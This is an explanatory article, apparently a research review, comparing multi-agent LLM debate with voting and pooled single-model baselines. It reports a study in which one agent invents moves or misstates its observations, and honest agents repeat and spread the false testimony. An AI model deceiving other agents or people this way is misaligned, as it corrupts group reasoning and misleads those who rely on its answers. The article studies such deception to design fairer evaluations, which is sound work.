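Groups whose agents revised alone scored higher than groups that debated in all six cases, although neither of Llama's differences was significant. The control was an independent vote, since no agent saw another's work. Both used 30 responses, and the control used fewer than half as many tokens. However, its responses consisted of ten initial answers, each revised twice, so the result doesn't show how a plain vote over 30 samples would have compared.

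The limit of 350 tokens per response is a more likely cause of the 70.0% in the table than persuasion. If Ministral's agents had been giving in to their peers, they should have ended up agreeing more than agents that revised alone, but agreement was 42.3% after debate and 55.2% after revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the limit made 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers unusable, and they raised it to 1,024. They kept it at 350 on GSM-Hard, where they report 3,384 output tokens per problem for debate. If that figure covers the ten responses of the last round, as their table's label suggests, the average response was 338 tokens long and many must have hit the limit. In the other cases, agents dropped between 7% and 21% of their right answers.

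On GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents did better when they read solutions to unrelated problems before revising than when they debated the problem at hand. Groups in this third condition scored 63.2%, 4.4 points higher than the debating groups. The unrelated solutions may have supplied useful arithmetic patterns, but they couldn't have led the agents to a shared wrong answer.

### What if no agent has enough evidence to answer?

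Every agent in these studies could attempt the question alone. A vote is a poor baseline when the evidence is spread across the group, because most voters have no basis for an answer.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, built 120 stories in which people move an object from place to place. Each of five agents plays a character who was present for only part of the story, but together they have enough information to work out where the object ended up. The researchers ran every story with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 agents. The agents first voted privately based on what they had seen, then read one another's testimony and discussed it for three rounds. They could also vote "unknown".

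Before discussion, more than 75% of the votes were "unknown" and no group had a majority for the right answer. After discussion, 72.5% of the groups did. Extra votes from the same isolated agents could not have produced this, because each agent's prompt lacked facts that it could get only by communicating with the others.

In a second version of each story, an agent that had seen the object's final location lied about it. It might invent a later move, claim to have watched for longer than it had, or present an old report as recent. Only 14.2% of the groups reached a majority for the truth, 58.3 points lower than in the honest version. About half of the failed groups settled on the false location, and the rest reached no agreement or answered "unknown". Grok-4.5 had the highest score in the honest version and the lowest in the deceptive one, falling by 79.2 points.

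Yan and colleagues excluded the liar's vote from both versions and required at least three of the other four agents to be right, so this fall came from the false testimony changing honest agents' answers, not from the liar's own vote. Those agents repeated the testimony to one another, and it kept spreading even when the liar left the discussion. Adding observers who had seen nothing themselves reduced the number of false majorities but didn't help the groups find the truth.

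The lie also changed the available evidence, so the errors don't necessarily show that discussion is bad at handling lies. If an agent claims that someone moved the object back after everyone else had left, the honest agents may have nothing that contradicts it. Even a perfect reader might then answer "unknown" or accept the false location.

#### One model with all the pieces

A fair comparison gives a single model all the information the group had, both true and false. Giving it only one agent's fragment would make the group look far better than it is, for the same reason that comparing the group with one misled model does.

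1. Put every agent's evidence into one prompt and label each piece with the agent it came from, because a reader needs the sources to spot contradictions.
2. In the deceptive version, replace the liar's true observation with its false testimony. The honest agents never see what the liar really saw, so the single model shouldn't either. If the liar keeps arguing during the discussion, include those statements too.
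3. Allow the same answers, including "unknown".
4. Match the discussion's compute and report both the average sample and the vote, as before. Sample at a temperature above the 0 that Yan and colleagues used, and count a success by the group's rule, which in this case is three right answers out of four.
5. Run a version with the liar's evidence missing altogether. This separates the harm done by the lie from the harm of losing a witness.

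Suppose the single model is right on 90% of the honest stories. If it falls to 30% when one piece of testimony is false, its accuracy has dropped about as much as the groups' did, and the lie is enough to explain their failure. If it falls only to 70%, the stories contained enough evidence to overcome the lie, and the groups failed to use it in discussion. If the single model scored below the groups on stories with or without the false testimony, that would favour discussion, which might help by making agents question each piece in turn.

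The same baseline also works for agents that search the web separately. The single model should get every page that any agent found, including the false ones. Dilution can't protect the model from those false pages, but the model can compare the sources directly.

Pooling isn't always possible, because the combined evidence may not fit in a context window or the agents may belong to organisations that can't share their records. Discussion then lets the agents use evidence that, in practice, can't all be given to a single model. The pooled result still shows how much accuracy is lost because the evidence stays divided.
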